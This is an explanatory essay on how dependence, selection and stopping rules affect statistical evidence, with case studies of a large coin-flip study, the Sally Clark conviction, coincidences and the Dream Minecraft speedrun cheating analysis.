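A streak can be more probable than multiplication implies even when no event affects another and nothing happens to them all at once. Suppose half the printers in an office never jam and the other half jam on one job in five, so that on average they jam on one job in 10. If someone picks a printer without knowing which kind it is, the probability that it jams on four jobs in a row is 1/2 × (1/5)<sup>4</sup>, or 0.0008, which is eight times the 0.0001 found by multiplying the average rate by itself. Each printer's jams are independent. But as with a coin that may have two heads, the first jam raises the probability of another, from 10% to 20%, because only the bad printers jam.

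The probability that two events both happen is the square of the average chance plus the variance of the chance, which measures how much it differs between devices. Any variation therefore makes pairs more common than they would be if every device had the average chance.

### A study of 350,757 coin flips

The physics of a coin flip allows for a slight dependence between flips, even though they are the standard example of independent trials. People usually make a coin wobble as it spins, so its axis changes direction in flight and the coin spends a little more time with its starting side facing up. In 2007, Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery used a physical model and measurements of real flips to predict that a coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time.

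Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* with 350,757 flips by 48 people, who used 44 kinds of coin. Five bachelor students made 75,036 of the flips for their theses, another 35 people made 203,440 at coin-flipping marathons of up to 12 hours, and people who answered a call on Twitter made the remaining 72,281.

Everyone flipped coins in sequences of about 100 and filmed them. They chose the starting side of the first flip at random, caught the coin in their hand, recorded which side was up, and started the next flip with that side up. If they failed to catch the coin, they repeated the flip from the same starting side.

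The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, or 50.8%. They landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.0%, and the Bayes factor favoured no bias towards heads or tails by about 5.5 to 1. The chance of heads was therefore about one half, as people assume, but successive results were not independent. Each flip started with the last result facing up, so the coin was slightly more likely to repeat that result than to change it.

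A coin's slight tendency to land on the side it started on has little effect on the probability of 14 heads in a row. If each flip has a 50.8% chance of repeating the last result, 14 heads are about 1.2 times as probable as with independent flips. But one of the 48 people who flipped the coins got the starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 flips. At that rate, 14 heads would be about 11 times as probable as with independent flips, although heads and tails would still be equally common in the long run.

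A bias this small shows up only when a great deal of very weak evidence accumulates. When the prediction of exactly 51% is compared with 50%, each same-side landing multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.02, adding 0.0286 bits, and each opposite-side landing multiplies it by 0.98, subtracting 0.0291 bits. Over the whole study, the gains total about 5,088 bits and the losses about 5,033. The difference of 55 bits is a ratio of about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in favour of 51%. Each of those bits took an average of 6,400 flips, whereas fourteen heads in a row provide one bit per toss in favour of a two-headed coin.

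Bartoš and colleagues used an alternative hypothesis that put most of its weight on chances between 50% and 52%, and got a Bayes factor of 1.76 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

### Why differences between people weaken the evidence

That Bayes factor assumes that every flip had the same chance of landing on its starting side, no matter who flipped the coin. But the share of same-side landings ranged from 48.7% to 60.1% across the 48 people. Bartoš and colleagues therefore reanalysed the flips with models in which each person could have a different bias, and the Bayes factor for an overall same-side bias fell to 2,359.

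The fall occurs because flips by the same person are not separate pieces of evidence about people in general. Another 10,000 flips by one student would measure that student's bias more exactly but would add little evidence about whether most people have one. The number of people therefore matters as well as the number of flips, and a group of only 48 might by chance include several unusually wobbly tossers.

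Allowing for differences between people makes the estimate much less certain and removes most of the evidence against 50%. In the simple analysis, the chance of a same-side landing has a 95% probability of being between 50.6% and 50.9%. When people can differ, the range is 50.5% to 51.5%, nearly three times as wide. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, and the estimate is about nine standard errors above 50% in the simple analysis and about four in the other. If an estimate is z standard errors from the stated chance, the likelihood ratio favoring the best-fitting alternative is about e<sup>z²/2</sup>, which is roughly 10<sup>18</sup> for the simple analysis and 3,000 for the other.

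The larger Bayes factor is calculated correctly, but it compares the hypothesis that everyone has a chance of exactly 50% with the hypothesis that everyone shares a chance near 51%, and neither is true. The evidence that people differ is far stronger than the evidence for an average bias, with a Bayes factor of 3.10 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Bayes factor of 2,359 for an average bias is still strong evidence, and someone who began with even odds should end up 99.96% sure of that bias.

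The result doesn't depend on a few extreme tossers either, since leaving out the four people with shares above 53% lowers the factor to 787. A more serious worry is that the participants knew the hypothesis and might have influenced their flips. The videos showed nothing suspicious, but Bartoš and colleagues accept that only a study that conceals its purpose from participants could rule this out.

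### The Sally Clark case

In November 1999, an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and Harry in January 1998, aged eight weeks. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified at the trial about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, a diagnosis for babies whose deaths remain unexplained after a thorough investigation. *Clark, R v* (Kay, 2003), the Court of Appeal judgment explaining why the court later freed Clark, describes his testimony in detail.

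Meadow took a figure of 1 in 8,543 for the chance of a SIDS death in a family like the Clarks, with no smokers, at least one wage and a mother over 26. He squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. He said that with about 700,000 births a year in Britain, this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a British horse race, four years running. Races between different horses in different years can reasonably be treated as independent, but the deaths of two brothers may not be, because brothers share parents and a home.

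The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that squaring is valid only if SIDS deaths within a family are independent, and that nobody had given evidence that they are. Unknown genetic or environmental factors might well make some families more prone to SIDS, so that a second death would be much more likely after a first. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) added that the error almost certainly worked against the defendant, and that the figure of once in a hundred years was also wrong because it applied a rate for one kind of family to all British births. The study that Meadow used included a warning that its figures did not allow for other factors that run in families, but the jury did not see it.

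The figure for one death was uncertain too. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which the statistician wrote for Clark's appeal, estimated that the study was compatible with 0.04 to 0.32 SIDS deaths per 1,000 births in such families; Meadow used 0.117. Squaring the highest of these rates gives about 1 in 10 million. *Probability, Justice, and the Risk of Wrongful Conviction* (Rosenthal, 2015) points out that Meadow's figure allowed for family features that reduce the risk but not for the sex of the babies, although SIDS is twice as common in boys. The SIDS rate for all families was 1 in 1,303.

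### How far the deaths depend on each other

The philosopher Sesardic defended Meadow against the statisticians in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007). Whether SIDS deaths are independent is a question for medical research, and several researchers had concluded that later siblings faced little or no extra risk. Parents who have lost one baby may also take great care of the next, which would make a second death less likely. After reviewing the studies, Sesardic thought a second death was at most about four times as probable as a first. That would raise the probability of two deaths in a family from 1 in 73 million to 1 in 18 million, which is still tiny.

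Other estimates were higher. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, reports that the mathematician Ray Hill put the risk to siblings at between 10 and 22 times the average. By 2004 Hill had lowered this to between 5 and 10 times, according to a submission to the Folbigg Inquiry, which examined another mother's convictions in Australia.

| Second SIDS death compared with a first | Two deaths, starting from 1 in 8,543 | Two deaths, starting from 1 in 1,303 |
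|---|---|---|
| Equally probable (independence) | 1 in 73 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 4 times as probable | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 424,000 |
| 10 times as probable | 1 in 7.3 million | 1 in 170,000 |
| 22 times as probable | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 77,000 |

The choice of starting rate matters more than any of these estimates of dependence, because squaring the rates turns a sixfold or sevenfold difference between them into a 43-fold one.

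Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (2023) later tested independence directly in *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, using Danish records to follow 2,384 siblings of babies who had died of SIDS between 1978 and 2016. Eight of the siblings also died of SIDS, 4.27 times the rate in the general population after allowing for age, sex and year. Without any extra risk, just under two deaths would have been expected. Sesardic had accepted a fourfold risk as an upper limit 16 years earlier, and eight deaths are about 240 times as probable with that risk as with no extra risk. The exact size of the increase is much less certain, since eight deaths are compatible with about 2 to 8.5 times the population rate.

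Some of this increase comes from differences between families, as with the office printers. In the study Meadow used, the risk ranged from 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors to 1 in 214 for families with all three. If one family in ten had the higher risk and the rest had the lower, a second death would be 6.7 times as probable as a first across the population, even if deaths within each family were independent. Meadow's starting rate already allowed for the three factors, so applying the full Danish increase to the Clarks may count those factors twice. Glinge and colleagues found a 3.5-fold increase after also allowing for the mother's age and education, but they had no data on smoking. Some of the deaths may also have been undetected killings, or may have had causes that a better investigation would have found.

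### Comparing two rare explanations

Two SIDS deaths in one family are still very improbable after correcting for dependence, so *How general is the natural frequency effect?* observes that the assumption of independence cannot have been the only mistake. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, repeating the argument from improbability. The Royal Statistical Society replied that two murders in one family are also very unlikely, and that the jury needed to know how the two explanations compared.

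To show what was wrong with the argument, Dawid applied it to murder. In 1996, 14 of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2.15 billion, so by the same reasoning Clark could not have murdered her sons. (The statement misprints 14 as 4 in the multiplication, but its result is correct.)

Dawid then used invented figures to show how a proper comparison would work. Suppose two SIDS deaths happen in 1 in 5 million families and two murders in 1 in 15 million. If those are the only possible causes, the odds for a family that has lost two babies are 3 to 1 in favour of SIDS before considering the medical evidence. If that evidence is five times as probable after murder as after SIDS, the odds become 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%, which would be far too low for a criminal conviction.

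The comparison is much harder with real data. Sesardic objects that squaring the probability of one death to get the probability of two is a worse mistake for murder than for SIDS, because a parent who has killed one baby without being caught is still looking after the next. He also argues that official figures undercount murders because some are recorded as SIDS. If 10% of recorded SIDS deaths were murders, a single SIDS death would be only 5.6 times as common as a single murder.

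Nobody knows how often an undetected killer kills again, and the comparison depends heavily on this number. Joyce used a rate of 10% and estimated that two SIDS deaths were about twice as probable as two murders. With her other figures, murder would become the more probable explanation if the rate were above about 22%. With Sesardic's figure of 5.6 and a fourfold risk of a second SIDS death, the threshold would be about 1.5%. Population statistics therefore aren't enough to determine which explanation was more probable, let alone to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Sesardic says he is not arguing about whether Clark was guilty.

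Both explanations also leave out other possible causes. Christopher's death was first attributed to a lung infection. After the trial, campaigners for Clark found laboratory results that the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed. The results showed bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid, and a defence expert concluded that Harry had probably died of natural causes. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because the jury had not heard this evidence. Kay explains that if either death was not SIDS, whether its cause was natural or not, the 1 in 73 million figure was "wholly irrelevant".

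Rosenthal writes that the jury convicted Clark purely on the basis of Meadow's calculation. The judgment doesn't support this, since most of the trial concerned medical evidence and the judge had warned the jury about the statistics. But Kay suspected that the figure had a major effect on the jury, and thought it would probably have been a sufficient reason to allow the appeal by itself. (The judgment says that the figure "grossly overstates the chance" of two such deaths, but the next sentence makes clear that it means the rarity.)

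### Telling a wrong chance from dependence

When a printer jams on four jobs in a row, it may jam more often than stated, or the four jams may share a cause. Printing more jobs straight away may not distinguish these explanations, because worn rollers and damp paper would both keep causing jams. Changing one condition at a time is more useful. Suppose the printer then gets through ten jobs on fresh paper without jamming. The probability of this is about 35% if damp paper caused the earlier jams and the stated chance is right, but 1 in 1,024 if the printer jams on half of all jobs. The likelihood ratio is about 360 to 1 in favour of the damp paper explanation. Trying the old paper in another printer would be a further check.

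Bartoš and colleagues encouraged people to swap coins because, if only one person had flipped each coin, an unusual result could have come from either the person or the coin. They found that the same-side bias clearly varied between people, but the evidence was about 5.6 to 1 against any variation between coins in the chance of heads.

Another condition to vary is which side of the coin faces up at the start. In an earlier experiment, Janet Larwood flipped a coin 20,000 times, always starting with heads up, and got 10,231 heads. We can't tell from her results alone whether the coin favoured heads or her flips tended to land on the side they started on. Priscilla Ku made another 20,000 flips, always starting with tails up. If the coins had favoured heads at Larwood's rate, Ku should also have got about 10,231 heads, but she got 9,986. That count is about 400 times as probable with a fair coin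 as with one that has Larwood's rate of heads. However, Ku got tails only 50.1% of the time, so she showed hardly any same-side bias. This is unsurprising, because people are now known to differ in how much of this bias they show.

When nobody can repeat the trials, the order of past results may still show whether they are independent. If they are, the event should be as common after an occurrence as after a miss, even if the stated chance is wrong. The coin flips fail this test because heads made up 50.0% of results but were slightly more common after heads than after tails. The Danish study applied a similar test to families. Differences between devices or families can produce the same pattern, so it is best to compare results from the same device when there are enough of them.

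Long records can also show that a chance changes over time. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed each person's bias to change, they estimated that it averaged 51.5% at first and then declined, and that about 10,000 flips might nearly eliminate it. People may learn to flip with less wobble, though tiredness or fading attention could also explain the decline. Bartoš and colleagues recommend that future studies recruit many people who each make only a few thousand flips.

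## How many opportunities there were and what got reported

Even a very rare event is likely to happen somewhere if it has enough opportunities. If an event has a chance p on each try and the tries are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in N tries is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

A part with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses. The chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 uses and 95% after about 30,000.

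Someone who flips a fair coin until it lands heads 14 times running needs 32,766 flips on average. To get n heads in a row, this person must first get n − 1 in a row and then flip again. Half the time the extra flip is a head and the wait is over. The other half it is a tail, and the whole wait starts again. If W(n) is the average wait, then:

W(n) = W(n − 1) + 1 + ½ × W(n)

This simplifies to W(n) = 2 × W(n − 1) + 2. The average wait is 2 flips for one head, 6 for two in a row, 14 for three, and 2<sup>n+1</sup> − 2 for n in a row. Fourteen in a row takes an average of 32,766 flips, or about 45 hours at one flip every five seconds. The 350,757 flips that Bartoš and colleagues collected should have included roughly ten separate streaks of this length by chance.

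### Coincidences nobody predicted

In a 1989 paper, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller used this kind of arithmetic to explain why striking coincidences are common. Their law of truly large numbers holds that almost any outrageous event is likely to happen in a large enough sample. For example, when a woman won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months, newspapers put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is roughly the chance that one particular person will win two particular lotteries with one ticket for each. Because millions of Americans buy tickets, many of them every week, someone in the United States was more likely than not to win twice within seven years, according to a calculation Diaconis and Mosteller cite.

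People also create opportunities by comparing many things with each other. According to *Persi Diaconis on coincidence* (2013), an account of a lecture in Chicago, if people fall at random into C categories, about 1.2 × √C people are enough for an even chance that two share a category. That is 23 people for birthdays and about 120 for four-digit codes. Any two people have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a code, but 120 people form 7,140 pairs.

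Counting near misses makes coincidences more common still. A group of 14 people has an even chance of a match if birthdays one day apart count, and a group of seven does if birthdays up to a week apart count.

Most coincidences are also events that nobody specified beforehand, which makes their probability hard to calculate. *But some are more equal than others* (Hjort, 2017) describes a case where a calculation is possible. Two skaters at a Norwegian junior championship finished four races with exactly the same number of points, which Hjort says had never happened to the top two before. He calculates that two equally good skaters should tie like this about once in 350 competitions, or about once in 1,800 if their unofficial times must also match to the thousandth of a second. A tie for first place is an obvious thing to look for, but listing all the other results that would have seemed just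 as remarkable is much harder.

Diaconis and Mosteller gave other reasons for caution, in a passage that Carrier quotes. Someone who keeps predicting the same disaster will eventually be right, and the success seems more surprising if people forget the failed predictions. Some reported coincidences never happened, and many others have a hidden cause. Hjort, for example, was once in a café in a nearly empty part of northern Sweden when a boy reading a comic asked his grandmother whether she had heard of Professor Nils Lid Hjort. The Swedish Donald Duck magazine had published a three-page article by Hjort at about that time.

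### One streak among 10,000 people

A rare result can still be evidence even when many people had a chance to produce it. Suppose 10,000 people each flip a coin 14 times, and only one of them, Ana, gets all heads. We might want to know whether anyone in the group has a two-headed coin, or whether Ana does.

If every coin is fair, the expected number of people with 14 heads is 10,000/16,384, or 0.61, and the probability of exactly one is 33%. If one person has a two-headed coin, that person is certain to get 14 heads, and the probability that nobody else does is 54%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a two-headed coin somewhere in the group is therefore only about 1.6.

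This ratio always equals the number of people who got 14 heads divided by the number expected from fair coins. In a group of a million, about 61 people should get 14 heads with fair coins. If 61 did, that would be no evidence either way about whether one person had a trick coin.

The likelihood ratio for Ana's own coin is still 16,384, because the other people's flips are equally probable whether her coin is fair or has two heads.

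The two ratios give the same final odds when each is multiplied by its own prior odds. Suppose there was an even chance, before the flips, that one person in the group had a two-headed coin. The prior odds that somebody had one were 1 to 1, and multiplying by 1.6 gives 1.6 to 1. The prior odds that Ana had it, compared with nobody having it, were only 1 to 10,000, and multiplying by 16,384 also gives 1.6 to 1. The answers agree because everyone else has flipped a tail, so only Ana could have the two-headed coin.

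The size of the group matters less if there was already a reason to suspect Ana. If she had a 1 in 10 chance of carrying a two-headed coin before the streak, the streak raises the odds that she had one to about 1,800 to 1. It would be a mistake to excuse her because somebody among 10,000 people was quite likely to get 14 heads.

### Reports that leave out the misses

Ana's streak may become known only because it is striking. This selection effect does not always weaken the evidence. Suppose a journalist who knows nothing about the coins interviews someone who got 14 heads. Once Ana has her streak, she is equally eligible whether her coin is fair or two-headed, so the ratio for her coin remains 16,384.

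The case is different when Ana chooses which of her own flips to report. Suppose she flips 28 times and truthfully lists 14 flips that landed heads, without mentioning the others. A fair coin gives at least 14 heads in 28 flips about 57% of the time. If she would have made such a list whenever she could, the ratio is only about 1.7. If she instead flipped 32,766 times and released a video of one streak of 14 heads, a fair coin would have produced such a streak about 63% of the time, so the ratio would be about 1.6.

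The likelihood has to be the probability of the report, which depends on how the reporter chose what to include. The same problem arises in scientific journals when researchers don't publish their unsuccessful studies. A reader who takes each published result at face value is like someone who sees only the flips where Ana got heads.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Sometimes nobody knows how many opportunities there were. Hacking (1987), in *The inverse gambler's fallacy*, argued that it can be a mistake to infer a large number from the rare event itself. In his example, a gambler enters a room just as someone is about to roll two dice. The roll is a double six, and the gambler concludes that there have probably been many rolls already that night.

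Hacking's gambler sees a double six and infers that the dice have been rolled many times already. This reverses the ordinary gambler's fallacy, in which people expect past rolls to change the next one. The roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many rolls came before it, so the likelihood ratio between a long night of rolling and a short one is 1. Someone who sees a part fail and infers that it must have had thousands of earlier uses makes the same mistake, unless parts wear out.

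Bostrom (2000) explains in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* that the inference becomes reasonable if the gambler has to wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. Suppose the players planned to roll either once or up to 100 times. The gambler's probability of getting in is 2.8% with one roll and 94% with up to 100, so being let in favours the longer plan by about 34 to 1.

Hacking argued that the gambler goes wrong by describing the evidence too vaguely. A double six at some point in the night is more probable if there were many rolls, but the gambler knows that this roll was a double six. Hacking compared this to explaining the death of John, who drowned in Lake Ontario. It follows that John drowned in either Lake Ontario or the Gulf of Mexico. If there was a hurricane in the Gulf at the time, it might best explain that vaguer fact, but it has nothing to do with his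 death.

Hacking was criticizing an argument in cosmology. Life seems to require physical constants within narrow ranges, and some people take this as evidence for many universes with different constants. Hacking objected to a version in which universes follow one another in time. According to *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, the philosopher Roger White later extended the objection to every kind of multiverse. White argued that other universes do not make it any more likely that this one would permit life.

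Three authors independently replied to Hacking in 1988 that his example leaves out a selection effect. Nobody can observe a universe without life, so we are more like a gambler who is let in only after a double six. Bostrom agrees and adds, against White, that once we know some universe permits life, learning that it is this one should not make it less likely that there are many. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) also concludes that the fallacy is real but that arguments for many universes don't commit it. Both sides agree about when the gambler's inference from the dice is a mistake.

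People commit the fallacy. Oppenheimer and Monin (2009), in *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, asked 108 Stanford students to imagine walking into a room and seeing a man flip a coin five times. Students who read that he got five heads guessed, on average, that he had already flipped the coin 16.2 times. Those who read that he got three heads and two tails guessed 8.7.

In a second experiment, students estimated how many times a man in a casino had rolled dice before they saw him. The average guess was 34.2 if they saw three sixes, 10.6 if they saw two sixes on two dice, and 3.2 if they saw two sixes and a three on three dice. Two sixes and a three are half as probable as two sixes on two dice, so the guesses followed how unusual a roll looked rather than how improbable it was. Not everyone commits the fallacy, though. When another group gave estimates for both a striking roll and an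 ordinary one, half gave the same number for both.

The students' guesses would have made more sense if the man had planned to keep flipping until he got five heads in a row, which takes 62 flips on average. Oppenheimer and Monin ruled this out by telling the students that they had walked in at an arbitrary moment.

### Flipping until the record looks suspicious

Suppose Ana suspects that a coin favours heads and keeps flipping it until the results seem to prove her right. If she reports every flip, stopping this way doesn't change the likelihood ratio for an alternative she chose beforehand. The probability of her record is the probability of the flips multiplied by the probability that she would stop after seeing them. Her decision to stop depends only on the flips, so the second factor is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio.

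Ana's plan does affect a p-value, as in Arbital's example of five heads and a tail. If she flips a fair coin exactly 20 times and then calculates a p-value for too many heads, it will be 5% or lower about 2% of the time. If she calculates one after each of the 20 flips, at least one will be 5% or lower about 10% of the time. With no limit on the number of flips, she is certain to get one that low eventually.

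Ana can't push a likelihood ratio up in the same way. Soares wrote a simulation to estimate how often up to 300 flips of a fair coin will, at some point, favour a 75% chance of heads over a 50% chance by at least 20 to 1. Turing's rule that the ratio averages 1 if the stated chance is right still applies when she can stop early, so the probability of ever reaching 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20. It is also more than about 1 in 30, because each head multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so the ratio is always below 30 when it first reaches 20.

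This protection disappears if Ana chooses the alternative after seeing the flips. If she waits long enough, a fair coin's share of heads will at some point be as many standard errors above one half as she likes, and she can then propose the chance of heads that fits the record best. At 3.1 standard errors (a p-value of about 0.001), a coin with that chance of heads is about 120 times as likely as a fair coin to produce the record. If Ana instead averages over a spread of alternatives chosen in advance, the probability that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is again at most 1 in 20.

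Even with a fixed alternative, someone who only needs to pass a threshold can choose an experiment that could pass it by chance. Suppose a regulator accepts any likelihood ratio of 10 or more. A fair coin has a 1 in 16 chance of landing heads four times in a row, which gives a ratio of 16 in favour of the coin having two heads. Three flips can never give a ratio above 8, so a dishonest experimenter would choose four. The limit on misleading results still holds for each experiment, but someone who can hide failed experiments can keep trying until one succeeds.

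### The Minecraft speedrunning dispute

In a speedrun, a player tries to finish a video game as fast as possible. In October 2020, the popular YouTuber Dream submitted a run of Minecraft that would have ranked fifth in its category. To finish quickly, players need two items that they get partly by luck. They get ender pearls by trading gold with creatures called piglins, and blaze rods by killing monsters called blazes.

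Volunteer moderators check these runs for cheating. The Minecraft Speedrunning Team (2020), in *Dream Investigation Results*, examined six consecutive livestreams and found that Dream had received pearls in 42 of 262 trades and rods from 211 of 305 blazes. The game's code gives a chance of 20/423, or about 4.7%, for pearls and 1/2 for rods, so the expected numbers were about 12 and 153.

Dream objected that his critics had cherry-picked the data. According to Dot Esports' *Dream Minecraft speedrun controversy*, he said the sample began when his luck started to look unusual and ended when he reached a personal best. It left out five other livestreams and thousands of attempts he had not broadcast.

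The team tried to allow for the greatest bias these choices could have introduced. For the stopping rule, they imagined a malicious manager who checks the p-value after every trade and ends the session once it is low enough. They calculated how often the normal game would give this manager a p-value as low as Dream's within the same number of trades. This correction roughly doubled the probability for pearls and multiplied the probability for rods by about five.

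Next, they allowed for the choice of livestreams. Dream had made 11, which contain 66 stretches of consecutive streams, and any of these might have attracted attention. They also allowed for 1,000 other players who might have been lucky instead. They applied these two corrections only to the pearls, because investigators had chosen the streams because of the pearls and looked at the rods afterwards.

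| | Ender pearls | Blaze rods |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 42 of 262 (16%) | 211 of 305 (69%) |
| Stated chance | 4.7% | 50% |
| Probability of a result at least this high | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Allowing for the stopping rule | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| Allowing for 66 stretches of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | no correction |
| Allowing for 1,000 players | 1 in 1.2 million | no correction |

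Multiplying the last two p-values would exaggerate the evidence, because many different pairs of p-values have an equally small product. The team used Fisher's method, which corrects for this. If the product is P, the combined p-value is P × (1 − ln P), which is about 1 in 680 trillion here. Finally, they assumed that investigators could have picked any two of ten kinds of random event, so they multiplied by 10 × 9, or 90, and got about 1 in 7.5 trillion.

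Some news reports, including one from Dot Esports and Vice's *Huge 'Minecraft' Streamer 'Dream' Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal*, gave 1 in 177 billion as the final figure, but that is the uncorrected probability for the pearls alone.

Dream commissioned a reply from an anonymous astrophysicist, who thought the team had not corrected enough. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's (2020) blog post about the report gives the reply's figure as 1 in 10 million. One criticism was that there were 37 kinds of random event to choose from, not ten. The team disagreed, but said that using 37 would not change their conclusion. The combined p-value would be multiplied by 37 × 36 instead of 90, giving about 1 in 510 billion.

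The reply also made a larger correction for stopping. Players usually stop trading once they have enough pearls, so each run tends to end on a success. Another commenter on Gelman's blog explains that this hardly matters when the data include every run, successful or not, because the next run continues the same sequence of trades. Similarly, someone who pauses after each head will still get heads in about half of all flips. Only the decision to end the whole series can introduce a bias, and the team had already allowed for that.

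Even a probability of 1 in 10 million does not support Dream much. The reply argued that this was not low enough to rule out the normal drop rates, and that a strong case for cheating would need other evidence that someone had modified the game. No p-value gives the probability that Dream cheated, but his results, unlike the Philippine lottery draw, had a plausible alternative explanation. A modified game can raise both drop rates, which would make his results far more probable.

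We can judge Dream's game more directly with the calculation used for Ana's coin. Allowing for 1,000 players helps to estimate whether anyone in the community would ever be this lucky, but other players' luck does not change the likelihood ratio for Dream's game. If every possible drop rate is equally plausible under the alternative, the Bayes factor against the stated rates is about 900 million for the pearls and 660 million for the rods, or about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> together. The choice of streams and items does matter, because investigators made it after seeing his results. Spreading the alternative evenly over 66 possible stretches of streams and 90 pairs of items still leaves a Bayes factor of about 10<sup>14</sup>. Even if only one player in a million would use a modified game, the odds would be about 100 million to 1 that Dream had.

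These odds don't account for a possible fault in the game's random number generator. The team examined the code and found that the game generates the two kinds of drop in different ways. A fault would have had to favour both items during six separate sessions, and apparently only for Dream. Gelman, who had not studied the case, suggested another run under controlled conditions, which would have avoided most of the argument about selection. If Dream's true rate for pearls was 16%, 100 new trades would typically have favoured that rate over the stated one by about 8,000 to 1.

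The team rejected the reply on 31 December 2020. They said there was "no feasible, legitimate way" to explain his results (quoted by Smith in *Dream's report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*). On 30 May 2021, Dream admitted that he had "actually been using a disallowed modification" during about six livestreams. Kotaku Australia quotes him as saying the moderators had been "mostly right". He said he had not known that the modification, which a developer had made for his other videos, was active. The drop rates can't show whether this is true, because a modification changes them in the same way whether the player uses it deliberately or by accident.

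## Why people misjudge which result is more suspicious

Most people who see a coin land heads 14 times in a row go by how suspicious the streak looks rather than working out a likelihood ratio. Psychologists have found that people who judge this way often rank results sensibly but misjudge how strong the evidence is, especially when it comes from many trials.

### Pictures of chance

In 1972, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge whether a sequence is random by how closely it resembles their picture of what chance produces. They called this resemblance representativeness. A representative sequence of coin tosses is about half heads, both overall and within each short stretch. HHTHT therefore looks more random than HHHHH, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

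People tend to expect fewer streaks than chance produces. *Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001) reviews earlier research showing that people who try to make up a random sequence of coin tosses switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time. A fair coin switches half the time, so the made-up sequences contain too few long runs. After a fair coin lands heads, the chance that the next four tosses will all be heads is 1 in 16. With a 60% switching rate, it would be only 1 in 39.

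People can also mistake a random scatter for a pattern. Late in the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, describes how R. D. Clarke tested this belief in 1946. Clarke divided 144 square miles of south London, where 537 bombs had fallen, into small squares and counted the bombs in each. The counts matched what he would have expected from a random scatter, which puts several bombs in some squares and none in others.

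### The gambler's fallacy and doubts about the coin

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after a run of heads, a fair coin is more likely to land tails. People can easily confuse it with doubting the coin, because both can start from a feeling that the streak is odd, but they lead to opposite predictions. After 14 heads, someone who commits the fallacy puts the chance of another head below 50%. Someone who knows the coin is fair puts it at exactly 50%. Someone who began by thinking every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible should put it at 15/16, or about 94%.

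The gambler accepts that the chance of heads is 1/2 in the long run but wrongly believes that a streak of heads makes tails more likely, even when the tosses are independent. The doubter thinks that the stated chance itself may be wrong, and a streak can justify that doubt.

The same mistaken idea of chance can also make people doubt a coin too much. Suppose someone believes that fair coins switch 60% of the time. They will think that a fair coin produces 14 heads in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.4<sup>13</sup>, or about 1 in 298,000, instead of 1 in 16,384. Their likelihood ratio in favour of a two-headed coin will be about 18 times too high. For five heads it will be only about 2.4 times too high, so the error grows with the length of the streak. This follows from the arithmetic and is not an experimental result. It applies only to people who accept that the coin might be unfair, since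 those who are certain that it is fair will just expect tails.

### Judging randomness by the evidence

Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who also worked on the tutorial about when streaks start to look suspicious, defend people who find HHHHH less random than HHTHT. In everyday life it is often more useful to work out what produced a sequence than how probable it was, and HHHHH is better evidence of an unfair coin. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore propose measuring how random a result x seems by:

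log [P(x given a random process) / P(x given a regular process)]

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio whose numerator is the likelihood under the stated chance, so a positive value favours the stated chance and a negative value counts against it. In their view, representativeness is this kind of evidence, so a sequence is representative of a fair coin if it supports the hypothesis that a fair coin produced it.

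For coin tosses, they take the regular process to be a coin of unknown bias, with the same even spread of chances as in the earlier Bayes factors. If n tosses include H heads, the ratio inside the logarithm is:

(n + 1) × (number of possible orders for H heads in n tosses) / 2<sup>n</sup>

HHTHT has three heads, which can come in 10 orders, so the ratio is 6 × 10/32, or about 1.9 to 1 in favour of chance. Five heads can come in only one order, so the ratio for HHHHH is 6/32, or about 5.3 to 1 against chance.

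A rival explanation, to which Griffiths gives a counterexample, is that people react to how rare a type of result is. Five heads would seem suspicious because few sets of five tosses are all heads, while many contain three heads and two tails. But a fair coin produces four heads in four tosses 6.25% of the time and exactly 15 heads in 23 tosses only 5.84% of the time, yet a jumbled sequence of 15 heads and 8 tails looks reasonably random. The second type is rarer because longer sequences come in more types, so each type tends to be rarer. The impression of randomness is consistent with the log-ratio measure, by which four heads favour an unfair coin by 3.2 to 1 and the longer sequence favours a fair coin by about 1.4 to 1.

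### Guesses sent to a radio station

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested their measure on data from 1937, when the Zenith corporation broadcast programmes in which a group of psychics tried to transmit random sequences of five symbols, such as heads and tails or light and dark, to listeners at home. Listeners posted back the sequences they thought they had received. The transmitted sequences had no systematic effect on the 20,099 responses, but the listeners strongly preferred some sequences to others.

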